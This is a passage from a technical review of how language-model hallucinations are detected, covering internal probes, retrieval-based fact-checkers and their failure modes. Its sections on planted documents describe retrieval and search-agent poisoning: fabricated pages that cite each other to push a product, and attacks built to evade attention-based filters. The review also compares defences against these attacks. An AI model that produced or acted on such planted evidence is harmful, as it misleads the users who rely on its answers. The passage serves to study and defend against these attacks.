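Associated errors are most common on subjects that appear often in a model's training text. Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for this frequency and divided the people they studied into three groups by page views. The table shows LLaMA's answers for the least and most popular groups.

| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
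|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors rise from about 1% of all errors to 29%. Cheang and colleagues argue that these errors may make up a substantial share of those people see in practice, because people often ask about well-known subjects. That is plausible, though guesses were still more common than associated errors even for the most popular people.

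Other work from 2026 also separates familiarity from accuracy. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), on a Polish family of models, describes the models as recognizing a person or place long before they have reliable facts about it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) interprets its internal signal as familiarity, not truth, and cites Cheang and colleagues in support. On multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the model chose an obscure option or a famous one, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. The size of that fall depends on how often a famous option was the right answer, but the flat confidence fits the pattern in LLaMA's answer probabilities.

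### How well the argument holds up

Part of the contrast follows necessarily from the labels. Unassociated errors are defined by their weak dependence on the subject, so a probe that detects this dependence will find them easily. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their attention results. As a check, they corrupted the activations of the subject's tokens and of the last token, neither of which they had used for the labels. Both changes affected correct answers and associated errors strongly and unassociated errors much less. Popularity, which was also not used for the labels, shows the same gap in detection.

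The threshold is arbitrary. An error just below the average counts as unassociated, although many correct answers have an even smaller divergence. The threshold may also make associated errors a little easier to detect, because they all have an above-average divergence and many correct answers don't. A fairer test would compare associated errors with correct answers that depend on the subject just as strongly.

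In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked each question three times and separated wrong answers that recurred from those that varied. This rule led to similar circularity. Recurring errors made up 59% to 77% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors, depending on the dataset, and 62% to 67% of Llama-3.1-8B's. These shares are far above Cheang's 16%, but a recurring error need not involve a strong association with the subject. One model answered three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball, which could be a stable guess.

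A detector based on disagreement between a model's answers fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55 for these recurring errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for varying ones. When Darshan and colleagues kept the same two groups of errors but measured variation in the wording or meaning of the full responses, the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. For two models that write by gradually filling in masked text, they also built a detector from the steps of a single answer. It reached 0.60 to 0.79 on recurring errors, so these errors can be detected, though less easily.

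#### Would a better probe find them?

Probes did poorly on associated errors even when Cheang and colleagues trained them on 1,000 such errors. A more flexible probe or more data could still help. Bhandari and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of training examples and found that small neural networks beat the best linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on new TriviaQA questions. They conclude that models carry a correctness signal that transfers between datasets. But a probe could also reach their AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.76 by detecting recall, because recalled answers are right more often than guesses. The added word "True" or "False" doesn't rule this out, because a neural network can combine that word with a sign of recall.

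Results from Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, are harder to explain by recall alone. They tested what Llama-3.1-8B knew and classed 47.6% of its TriviaQA errors as "wrong knowledge", meaning that the model confidently held a false fact. Their best probe still reached an AUROC of 0.873 on TriviaQA. An AUROC over mixed errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Even if the probe was perfect on every other error, it must have scored at least 0.73 on wrong knowledge, since 0.524 × 1 + 0.476 × 0.73 is about 0.87. This assumes that the detection test had the same share of wrong-knowledge errors. The probe may also have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, a shortcut that Cheang's four sentence templates largely remove.

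That possibility is a reason to be cautious about probe gains in general. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes on ordinary generated answers. But they also found a case where activations clearly contain more information than the model's replies. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half were invalid, while a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Cheang's conclusion shouldn't be extended to claims like these, because it concerns facts recalled from training, whereas here the model can work out the answer from the prompt.

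#### Size and training

LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B are small models from 2024. It is unclear whether larger models separate false associations from facts more clearly, but there is little sign that size alone helps. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used probes on activations from before the answer began to distinguish questions the model could answer from those it got wrong in all eight attempts. This task is close to the easy half of Cheang's comparison, and the AUROC fell from 0.953 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 0.923 and 0.890 for Gemma models with 12 and 31 billion. A larger model also has to guess at fewer facts. If LLaMA's results for popular people are a guide, associated errors would then make up a larger share of its remaining errors.

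In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters and reached a more favourable view of probes. Like Cheang and colleagues, they blocked attention from the key words of the question, but they tracked changes in the probe's verdict instead of the model's answer. Some verdicts flipped, while others hardly changed because the probe relied on the generated answer itself. Detection methods that account for this difference raised AUROC by up to 10%. Luo and colleagues describe both patterns as signals of truthfulness, but the verdicts that flipped tended to involve popular subjects and questions the model answered well, and a signal of recall would show the same tendency.

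Training may matter more than model size. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with predictors given only the question. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own questions, using activations improved predictions of whether the model would answer correctly by at most about 3 percentage points. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA and TriviaQA, the improvement was 21 to 25 points. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B changed the improvement by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's later training included refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Such training might strengthen an internal sign of error. Cheang and colleagues used the base version of LLaMA, which had not gone through this stage, so repeating their test on the chat version could help check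 this explanation.

### False association and false belief

An associated error may be an honest error, where the model has stored a false fact, or the model may have stored the right fact but followed a stronger association. Cheang's labels combine these cases because both depend on the subject.

Tong and colleagues separate them by checking the underlying facts. In one example, the model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes a musician with the label Warner Bros. Records who was not associated with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. The researchers suggest that the model links Clapton more strongly with the record label.

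Their detector looks for such links by changing the question. It suppresses each keyword in turn, removes the one that most affects the choice between the two candidates, and repeats the process with the remaining words. If a misleading keyword caused the error, removing it often shifts the model to the right answer. If the original answer was right, removing the decisive keyword usually leaves the model undecided. On the scientist questions from Hu and colleagues for which the model knew the relevant facts, a classifier trained on these changes reached an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for probes.

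A fixed reading of the activations can therefore miss an error that a second run with altered input reveals. But the second method needs many runs per question, a rival answer to compare, and a model that has the right fact available. The AUROC fell to 0.794 on the full set of scientist questions, which includes facts the model hasn't learned. When the stored fact is itself false, Tong and colleagues regard outside evidence as the most direct check.

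### When the probe is quiet and the documents disagree

In a combined detector, a high probe score suggests the model was guessing, while a low score suggests it drew on something it had learned, which may still be wrong. If a reliable document about the right person contradicts the claim, a low probe score is a poor reason to doubt the document. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding fact-checking or retrieval to internal signals.

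Any method that combines probe scores with outside evidence has to allow for associated errors, which look like correct recall inside the model. If the method averages the two with equal weight, a very low probe score can cancel a correct refutation. If it searches for evidence only after a probe alarm, it will never check many associated errors. UniFact's pipeline avoids both problems, but it uses an internal score when the documents are inconclusive, and that score will often be low for an associated error. Such a claim should remain unverified rather than be accepted as true.

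This situation is less common than it might be because associated errors cluster around well-known people, about whom there are many documents. Guesses are concentrated among obscure people, for whom a search is more likely to find nothing and a probe is most useful.

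## When the search or the reading of its results goes wrong

A document deserves more trust than a quiet probe only if it is accurate and about the right subject, and the judge reads it correctly. A fact-checking system's overall accuracy doesn't show which of these conditions failed. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) recorded the evidence at every step from the document collection to the final verdict, so they could find the step where each error arose.

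### Tracing errors to their stage

Of the 293 claims the researchers checked, 193 came from FEVER and its harder successor FEVER 2.0, which both rely on Wikipedia, and 100 were real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset with evidence from the web. They ran each claim twice. In the first run, the system searched a small collection of only the evidence chosen by the datasets' annotators. In the second, it searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, an average of about 550,000 archived web passages per claim.

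One search method was BM25 keyword search, as in UniFact. Another, dense search, turns the claim and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the passages by similarity to the claim. Hybrid search merges the two rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + r) points from each ranking, where r is its position counted from zero. A passage in twentieth place in both rankings gets 2/79 points (0.025), so it ranks above one that is first in one ranking and missing from the other, which gets 1/60 (0.017). A second model then reorders the results by reading each passage together with the claim. The researchers also tried following links between the entities named in the passages, but on the small collections this gave the judge the same passages as dense search.

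A search controller decides what to search for and when to stop. The table shows results for hybrid search on the full collections, except for the tool agent, which chose its own search methods.

| Controller | What it does | Model calls per claim | Accuracy on FEVER / FEVER 2.0 / AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Searches once, using the claim itself | 1.0–1.1 | 62% / 57% / 36% |
| Gate | Asks the model whether the passages suffice and, if not, searches for the missing fact | 2.3–2.7 | 65% / 56% / 34% |
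| Question ledger | Writes up to three questions, searches for each and follows up on open ones | 4.6 | 63% / 57% / 37% |
| Tool agent | Chooses each search, reads passages and decides when to finish | 7.7–10.9 | 66% / 52% / 42% |

A fifth controller fed the answer to one question into the next, for example by finding a company's founder before searching for the founder's birthplace. It often failed to complete its steps and lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy on the small collections, so the researchers left it out of the second run.

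Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters was the judge in every condition and also made the controllers' decisions. It read at most eight passages, marked whether each one supported or refuted the claim, and chose a verdict. Software then checked the verdict against four validation rules and replaced it with "not enough information" if it broke any of them. One rule was that a "supported" verdict had to rest on at least one passage that the judge had marked as supporting.

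The next table sorts the errors that hybrid search made with a single pass. It covers only claims for which the datasets supply evidence.

| Where the gap or fault appeared | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 (41%) |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 (31%) |
| The system found it but dropped it before judging | 2 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
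| A step failed to run properly | 4 (6%) | 2 (2%) |
| The judge had the evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 (90%) | 20 (22%) |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The small collections were designed to make searching easy, so nearly all the errors came after the search. On the full collections, 72% of the errors involved evidence that was absent or missed by the search. Such a gap doesn't always cause the error, because other documents may be enough. The system still judged 23 of 60 AVeriTeC claims correctly when at least one cited page was missing. The last category is also uncertain for AVeriTeC on the full collections, because the researchers could check only that the judge had received some passage from each cited page.

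The table leaves out 65 Wikipedia claims whose correct label is "not enough information", and these account for almost all the accuracy lost on Wikipedia. The system labelled 49 of them correctly with the small collections but only 14 with the full one. Many searches of the small collections could find nothing on the claim's subject. The full Wikipedia has pages on these subjects, and when the system searched it, the judge usually called the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the pages justified those verdicts.

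### Which changes helped

None of the controllers made up for the loss. The tool agent's apparent gains on two of the datasets were about as large as the difference between two runs of the single pass. Repeating that pass changed 32 of 293 verdicts and moved accuracy by two to five points, although the judge received the same request for all but one claim. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points below a single pass. In a more stable rerun on the full collections, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, but it used more than twice as many model calls.

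Better searching also didn't always lead to better verdicts. Hybrid search recovered the complete evidence for 11 more FEVER claims than keyword search, but verdicts on FEVER were slightly more accurate with keyword search (66% against 62%).

Changing the validation rules would be an easier improvement. On the small collections, the judge got 71 AVeriTeC claims right before the software applied the rules and 65 after. Most of the loss came from a rule meant for claims about what someone said. It blocked ten verdicts across the three datasets, seven of them correct. In one of these cases, the word "declared" triggered the rule, which blocked a refutation of the claim that Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, had declared its first coronavirus case as of March 11, 2020.

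In other cases, the judge's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge was given a passage that contradicts this, and its reasoning treated the claim as refuted, but it entered "supported". Because no passage backed this verdict, the software changed it to "not enough information". There were five such cases, and taking the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have corrected all of them.

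A larger judge may not solve these problems. Ten models given identical passages each returned "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims labeled supported or refuted in the datasets. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did so least often. All these results come from small samples, and the researchers had used the 293 claims while developing the system.

### More verdicts and more mistakes

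Adding search can also make a judge give verdicts too readily. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write 47 news reports from prompts that contained errors, such as a wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted and checked 697 claims by hand. GPT-4o then judged the claims twice, first from its own knowledge and then with up to five Google results per claim.

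| Claims | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 697, without search | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| All 697, with search | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| 165 true claims, without search | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| 165 true claims, with search | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| 532 false claims, without search | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| 532 false claims, with search | 72% | 13% | 16% |

Search raised the number of wrong verdicts from GPT-4o from 33 to 92, and the share of its verdicts that were right fell from 91% to 84%. Results still improved overall, but only because of the false claims; results on true claims got worse. Since three quarters of these claims were false, the same system could do worse with search than without it on a mostly accurate text.

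Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. GPT-4o received only short snippets, so full pages might have prevented some of these mistakes.

### How outside evidence fails

Sometimes the search finds no documents. One claim in GPT-4o's reports attributed a quotation to Michael Driscoll, the town manager of Watertown, Massachusetts. The search returned nothing, but GPT-4o still called the claim false and credited the words to the president of the town council. For another claim with no search results, it described the contents of snippets that didn't exist.

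An accurate document can mislead if it is outdated. The passage in the Milwaukee example stated that the county had no confirmed coronavirus cases on March 11, 2020, which was good evidence against a claim about that day. A checker that ignored dates could wrongly use the same passage to reject a claim that the county had cases in April. The checker therefore has to compare the date of the evidence with the date in the claim, as well as their subjects.

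Search engines also return pages about similar people or events. One of GPT-4o's reports described three shark attacks off Maine in the summer of 2024, the first on a man at Old Orchard Beach. The search found pages about an earlier attack that killed a woman near Bailey Island. GPT-4o concluded that the claim about the first attack was false because the 2024 attack wasn't Maine's first, but in the report "first" meant the first of the three.

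Several pages can agree because they all copied one source. If pages of some kind are wrong 10% of the time, three independent ones would all be wrong about once in a thousand cases. But if two of them copied the third, all three would be wrong in 10% of cases. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 models handle such agreement when they recommend products and services. In one test, a made-up institutional page promoted a product, a review cited that page, and a forum post cited both. The models recommended the product in 37% of cases on average, compared with 14% when there was only one authoritative-looking page. Repeating the same source did not increase its influence, but adding sources that looked different did. The paper tested recommendations, not verdicts on claims, but a judge that counts agreeing pages would also mistake disguised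 copies for independent evidence.

Finally, the judge can misread a correct document. One claim was that Aryna Sabalenka was the second seed at the 2024 Australian Open. The search found a report that called her "No. 2-ranked". GPT-4o first called the claim false, then explained that ranking and seeding usually match, and ended by calling the claim accurate. As in the Labor Day case, the evidence and most of the reasoning were right, but the stated verdict was wrong.

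### "No evidence found" and "refuted"

"No evidence found" means only that one search of one collection turned up nothing useful. Unlike a refutation, it counts against a claim only if the search would probably have found support had the claim been true. For example, GPT-4o wrote about a volcanic eruption near Worcester, Massachusetts. A real eruption there would have produced thousands of news stories, so finding none is strong evidence against it. Finding no record of a town manager's remark is much weaker evidence, because such a remark may never appear online.

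Systems that treat the two results alike will flag many true claims. On the full Wikipedia collection, hybrid search failed to return all the evidence for 19 of 128 claims, or 15%. If a search found nothing for 15% of true claims, and nine claims in ten were true, the system would wrongly flag 135 true claims out of 1,000 claims in total, more than the 100 that were false.

A test set with mostly false claims can hide this problem. Google returned nothing for 114 of the claims that Yao and colleagues tested. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of these and was right on 64. The researchers suggest that the empty list of results may have prompted it to guess "false", which is usually right when most claims are false.

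Accepting every claim that lacks evidence is no better, since it lets through invented details like the wrong composer in UniFact's *S.W.A.T.* example. A separate label for unverified claims avoids both mistakes, but the system should also record why it used the label. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 33 claims that were labeled "not enough information" although the judge had the complete evidence. The judge abstained in 15 cases, and validation rules overrode its verdict in the other 18. In all 33 cases, a system like UniFact's pipeline would fall back on its internal signal, even where the rules had blocked a correct refutation.

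### Planted documents

Some documents are deliberately misleading. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chat assistants cited non-credible sites, including News Pravda, which has links to Russia.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) measured how planted text affects a trained fact-checker. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses cases of a label or assigns the label wrongly. On LIAR-RAW, a dataset with six labels from "pants on fire" to "true", planted sentences made up 7.4% of the evidence collection and cut F1 from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.14. On a dataset with three labels, planted sentences made up 3.1% of the collection and F1 fell by only about 0.04, similar to the variation between training runs.

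The planted sentences were only in the training evidence, and the test evidence was clean. The figures therefore measure how much corrupted training evidence damages a fact-checker. They don't measure how often a planted page fools one trained on clean evidence.

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) tested the second situation by showing models fabricated evidence along with false claims. On a five-point scale of belief, GPT-5's average rating of the most subtle false claims rose from 1.9 to 3.9 after it read the evidence, and its rating of obvious falsehoods rose from 1.2 to 2.9. The models had no genuine documents for comparison, so a working search might reduce the effect.

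Qazi and colleagues compared three defences that filter the retrieved passages. Their own, GLAD, measures how much each passage differs from the others in meaning and vocabulary, and drops the ten most suspicious of twenty. GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted passages, compared with the roughly half that random deletion would remove. On LIAR-RAW it recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F1. TrustRAG, which sorts passages into two groups by meaning and deletes the smaller, recovered 47% to 70%. RAGDefender, designed for less fluent planted text, recovered less than 10%. The researchers did not test an adversary who knows about GLAD. A filter that removes outliers could also delete the genuine evidence if planted passages were in the majority.

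Filters can also do harm without an attack. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about fictional events, which a model can answer only from the documents. With no attack, TrustRAG deleted 91% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. GLAD caused no measurable loss on clean evidence in Qazi's tests.

In Chen's tests, the rate at which models recommended the planted product ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. A prompt telling models to examine and compare their sources reduced these recommendations but did not eliminate them. Later checks are a weak safeguard, since *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) found that search agents rarely verified a planted claim after adopting it.

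### When an internal signal can expose a planted document

The model that reads a planted document may show signs of its influence. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, gave Llama-3.1-8B five documents per question and replaced two of them with planted ones. The model's attention narrowed onto the planted documents. They measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ wₖ log₂ wₖ,

where wₖ is the share of attention that document k receives, adjusted for its length. If five documents get equal shares, H is 2.32. If two get 40% each and the other three split the rest, it falls to 1.84.

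A linear classifier trained on such attention measures detected the planted documents with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 on three datasets, using ten sampled answers per question. With a single answer, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.88. The classifier also worked when the planted documents failed to change the answer. RevPRAG, an activation-based detector, scored 0.71 to 0.75.

The planted documents made the model's answers more confident and more consistent, so a detector that measures uncertainty through word probabilities or repeated sampling would wrongly rate those answers as more reliable.

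Attention patterns can also mislead. Ren and colleagues used questions that require several documents, so attention is normally spread across them. A simple question with one useful document might produce the same narrow pattern without any attack. If every retrieved document is planted, there may be no genuine one for the model to neglect. Attackers can also try to evade an attention filter. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested a similar filter against attacks designed to do this and found a trade-off between avoiding detection and changing the answer.

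These signals exist only in the model that reads the documents. If the target model writes a claim from memory and a separate judge checks it, a planted document does not affect the target model's activations. A probe on the target model can then only provide a separate assessment of the claim. When the planted document supports a false claim that the model guessed, a high probe score may still flag the claim. When the claim is an associated error, the probe and the judge are both likely to accept it.

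A planted document that contradicts a true claim is harder to recognise. The probe score will usually be low while the judge labels the claim refuted, but the same combination occurs when a genuine document corrects an associated error. The checker therefore has to find out where the document came from and whether independent sources confirm it.

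## Probes trained with search results, and probes compared with search

UniFact's fact-checkers and the systems that Pavlíček and colleagues tested search for documents each time they check a claim. A developer can instead search in advance, use the results to label training examples, and train a probe to predict the labels. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes this design in general terms. The trained probe uses only activations, so it adds little delay.

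### Labelling long answers

Fact-checkers usually rewrite a long answer as atomic claims, which no longer line up with the tokens the model wrote. A probe that scores each token as it appears needs labels on the original text, so Obeso and colleagues label the entities in that text, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations.

To get answers full of such details, they started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual questions, and wrote about ten times as many more on biographies, court cases, research literature and specialised topics. After the target model answers a question, Claude 4 Sonnet picks out the entities, searches the web and labels each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". A real date attached to the wrong event counts as not supported. Claude occasionally labelled text that wasn't in the answer, so software discards any label whose text doesn't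 match the answer word for word.

The researchers treat both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as hallucinations, so their probe learns to flag details that search results didn't confirm as well as details that search results contradicted.

### Scoring each token

The linear probe reads each token's activations at a layer 95% of the way through the model and gives token i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

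Training has to allow for labels that cover more text than the error does. If a model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the words "born in" still carry the label "hallucinated". The training loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels, therefore has two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in s).

Here y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, s runs over the labelled entities, and BCE(y, p) is −ln p when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. The weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. If the three tokens of a hallucinated phrase score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the first part of the loss gives each 0.1 a penalty of 2.3 before weighting. The second part uses only the highest score, 0.9, and gives a penalty of 0.1. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later needs only one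 high score per hallucinated entity.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a version of the probe with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable adjustments to the model's weights. This version can change what the model writes, though an extra penalty during training kept the changes small. The table compares the AUROCs of both probes with the best of three uncertainty measures. Two use word probabilities. The third, semantic entropy, samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups.

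| Questions | Target model | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical) | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

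The probes' advantage is largest on long answers, where uncertainty is often about wording, as in UniFact's *Stagecoach* example. On TriviaQA, a plain entropy score beat the linear probe for the smaller model. All the TriviaQA scores are also inflated, because the researchers kept only questions the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC when applied to short ones. Probes trained on short answers remained about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many training examples they had. Most earlier probes were trained on short statements or answers, so their scores may be a poor guide to performance on a full page of text.

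An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. With the threshold set to flag 10% of correct entities, the LoRA probe on the 70-billion-parameter model caught 72% of hallucinated ones in LongFact answers. If one entity in ten were hallucinated, the probe would flag 72 hallucinated entities and 90 correct ones in every thousand.

The researchers also used a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B from answering short factual questions when any token scored above 0.5. Per thousand questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell, from 212 to 96.

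### Probes on extracted claims

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division into atomic claims. GPT-4o-mini splits each answer into self-contained claims, and a language model processes each one separately. The probe, a logistic regression or a set of decision trees, uses that model's activations at the claim's last token. The training labels came from a fact-checker with web search, whose verdicts the researchers treated as correct.

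They trained on answers about LongFact topics and tested on biographies of 30 people, which a separate checker had labelled using Wikipedia. AUROC rose from 0.73 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.76 for one with 405 billion. These scores are well below those of Obeso and colleagues, but the studies differ in subject matter, labels and amount of training data (1,500 to 4,500 claims per model). Training on biographies and testing on the more varied LongFact topics gave worse results, so a broad training set seems to help.

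The probes performed about as well as the best methods that compare many sampled answers, and used up to 100 times less computation. They need a second model to extract the claims, so they can't score an answer word by word as the language model writes it.

### Reading another model's text

Both groups also had the probed model read text that a different model had written, and ran the probe on its activations. Obeso and colleagues tested all pairs of five models and found that AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on a model's own text. Han and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.77 on text from the 405-billion-parameter model, about the same as the probe on the larger model itself.

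Transfer was weaker across model families. Han and colleagues' probes scored 0.62 to 0.71 on text from GPT-4o-mini. On older, human-labeled biographies, they scored 0.60 to 0.73 on those from InstructGPT and ChatGPT and 0.55 to 0.63 on those from PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to locate the exact token where a hallucination begins. They found that a second model's activations could match or beat those of the model that wrote the text, even when the second model was smaller. Their test sets were small, and one had only 57 tokens where a hallucination began.

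If a probe works nearly as well on a model that didn't write the claim, most of its signal can't depend on the internal state of the model that did. The signal must come from the reading model's information about the claim, or from the wording. In Obeso and colleagues' results, larger reading models made better detectors and text from larger models was harder to check, which fits this explanation. Such a probe resembles a language model used as a judge, except that the verdict is read from its activations instead of its written answer. It can help decide whether a claim is false, but not whether the model that wrote the claim internally represented it as true.

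### What advance searching saves, and what the probe inherits

Han and colleagues put the cost of checking claims with web search at about $6.60 per thousand claims, two thirds of which is for the searches. At that price, labelling a few thousand claims to train a probe would cost tens of dollars, while checking ten claims in each of a million answers would cost about $66,000.

Probes cost little to run, so they can also supply rewards during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to withdraw or correct its own doubtful claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled the examples, and probes trained to predict those labels then supplied the rewards, at about a ninetieth of Gemini's cost per reward. The resulting system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer errors before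 any correction. The rest came from corrections made after a probe flagged a claim, and from the effect of those corrections on later text, so most of the reduction depended on running the probes after training.

A probe trained this way learns the labeller's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. In the test with planted errors, Claude correctly labelled every error that it selected as an entity to check, but it failed to select about a fifth of them. The main long-answer tests score only selected entities, so these omissions don't lower the probe's AUROC. In a separate check, a person agreed with 84% of the labels, but the sample was only 50 entities, so the margin of error is about ten points either way.

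Systematic labelling mistakes don't cancel out over thousands of examples the way random ones partly do. If a search often fails to confirm true but obscure details, the probe can learn to flag details for being obscure, and doing so will raise its score on a test with labels from the same source. Labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, gave almost the same AUROC, but both labelling models come from one company and rely on web search, so they may share such mistakes.

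Entity labels are also less suited to false relations between real things, which Obeso and colleagues list as a main limitation. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", for example, the academy is real but the claim may be false. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases.

#### A fixed date

A probe trained with labels from a current search still relies on the facts in the target model, which stop at the model's training cutoff. Llama-2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf held the post at the cutoff, but Josh Shapiro has held it since January 2023. The facts in the model give a probe no basis for marking this answer false.

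*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness with 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. Existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency scored 0.49 to 0.56 at identifying facts that had changed after the cutoff. A linear probe trained to identify these facts scored 0.80 to 0.93 on six models. Its direction was almost perpendicular to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes, which helps explain why the existing methods failed.

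The model has no information about changes that happened after its training, so the new probe probably detects signs that a fact is likely to change, such as the type of office or how long someone had held it. The probe can therefore flag "Tom Wolf" for checking, but finding Shapiro's name requires a current source.

### A probe against a judge with search results

The second approach is to compare probes with search. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) introduces a probe called INTRA and compares it with a judge that reads search results. Both assessed single claims from many sources, including people and other models.

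INTRA starts by combining the activations of a claim's tokens into one set of numbers for each layer. For a claim with N tokens, it computes

h̄ₗ = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ hₗ,ᵢ, where αₗ,ᵢ = exp(θ · hₗ,ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θ · hₗ,ₖ).

Here hₗ,ᵢ holds the activations of token i at layer l, both sums run over all N tokens, and θ is a learned vector that determines each token's weight. If θ · h is 0, 0 and 2 for three tokens, their weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. This step, called attention pooling, lets the probe give more weight to an informative name or date, wherever it appears in the claim.

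A linear classifier then gives each layer's estimate that the claim is true:

pₗ = σ(W · h̄ₗ).

Finally, a regression combines the estimates from the middle third of the model, which is layers 11 to 22 in Llama-3.1-8B:

INTRA score = Σₗ βₗ · q(pₗ) + b.

A score of 0.7 may be unusually high for one layer and ordinary for another, so the function q puts the layers' estimates on a common scale. The researchers fit θ and W on one part of the training data and the weights βₗ on the other. On Llama, the full method, which uses several layers, averaged an AUROC of 0.777 over nine datasets, compared with 0.744 for layer 16 alone.

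#### The comparison

The judge is the same language model whose activations INTRA reads. It receives the claim, ten worked examples and the top five snippets from a Google search, then writes a short explanation and a verdict. The table shows average AUROCs over the nine datasets.

| Model | INTRA | Judge without search | Judge with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.777 |
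| Ministral-8B | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.765 |
| Average | 0.733 | 0.720 | 0.775 |

INTRA took 56 milliseconds per claim, while the judge with search took 950, about 17 times as long (Vazhentsev and colleagues round this to 20). On another measure, which focuses on how many flagged claims are false, the two methods scored almost the same on average (0.690 and 0.689).

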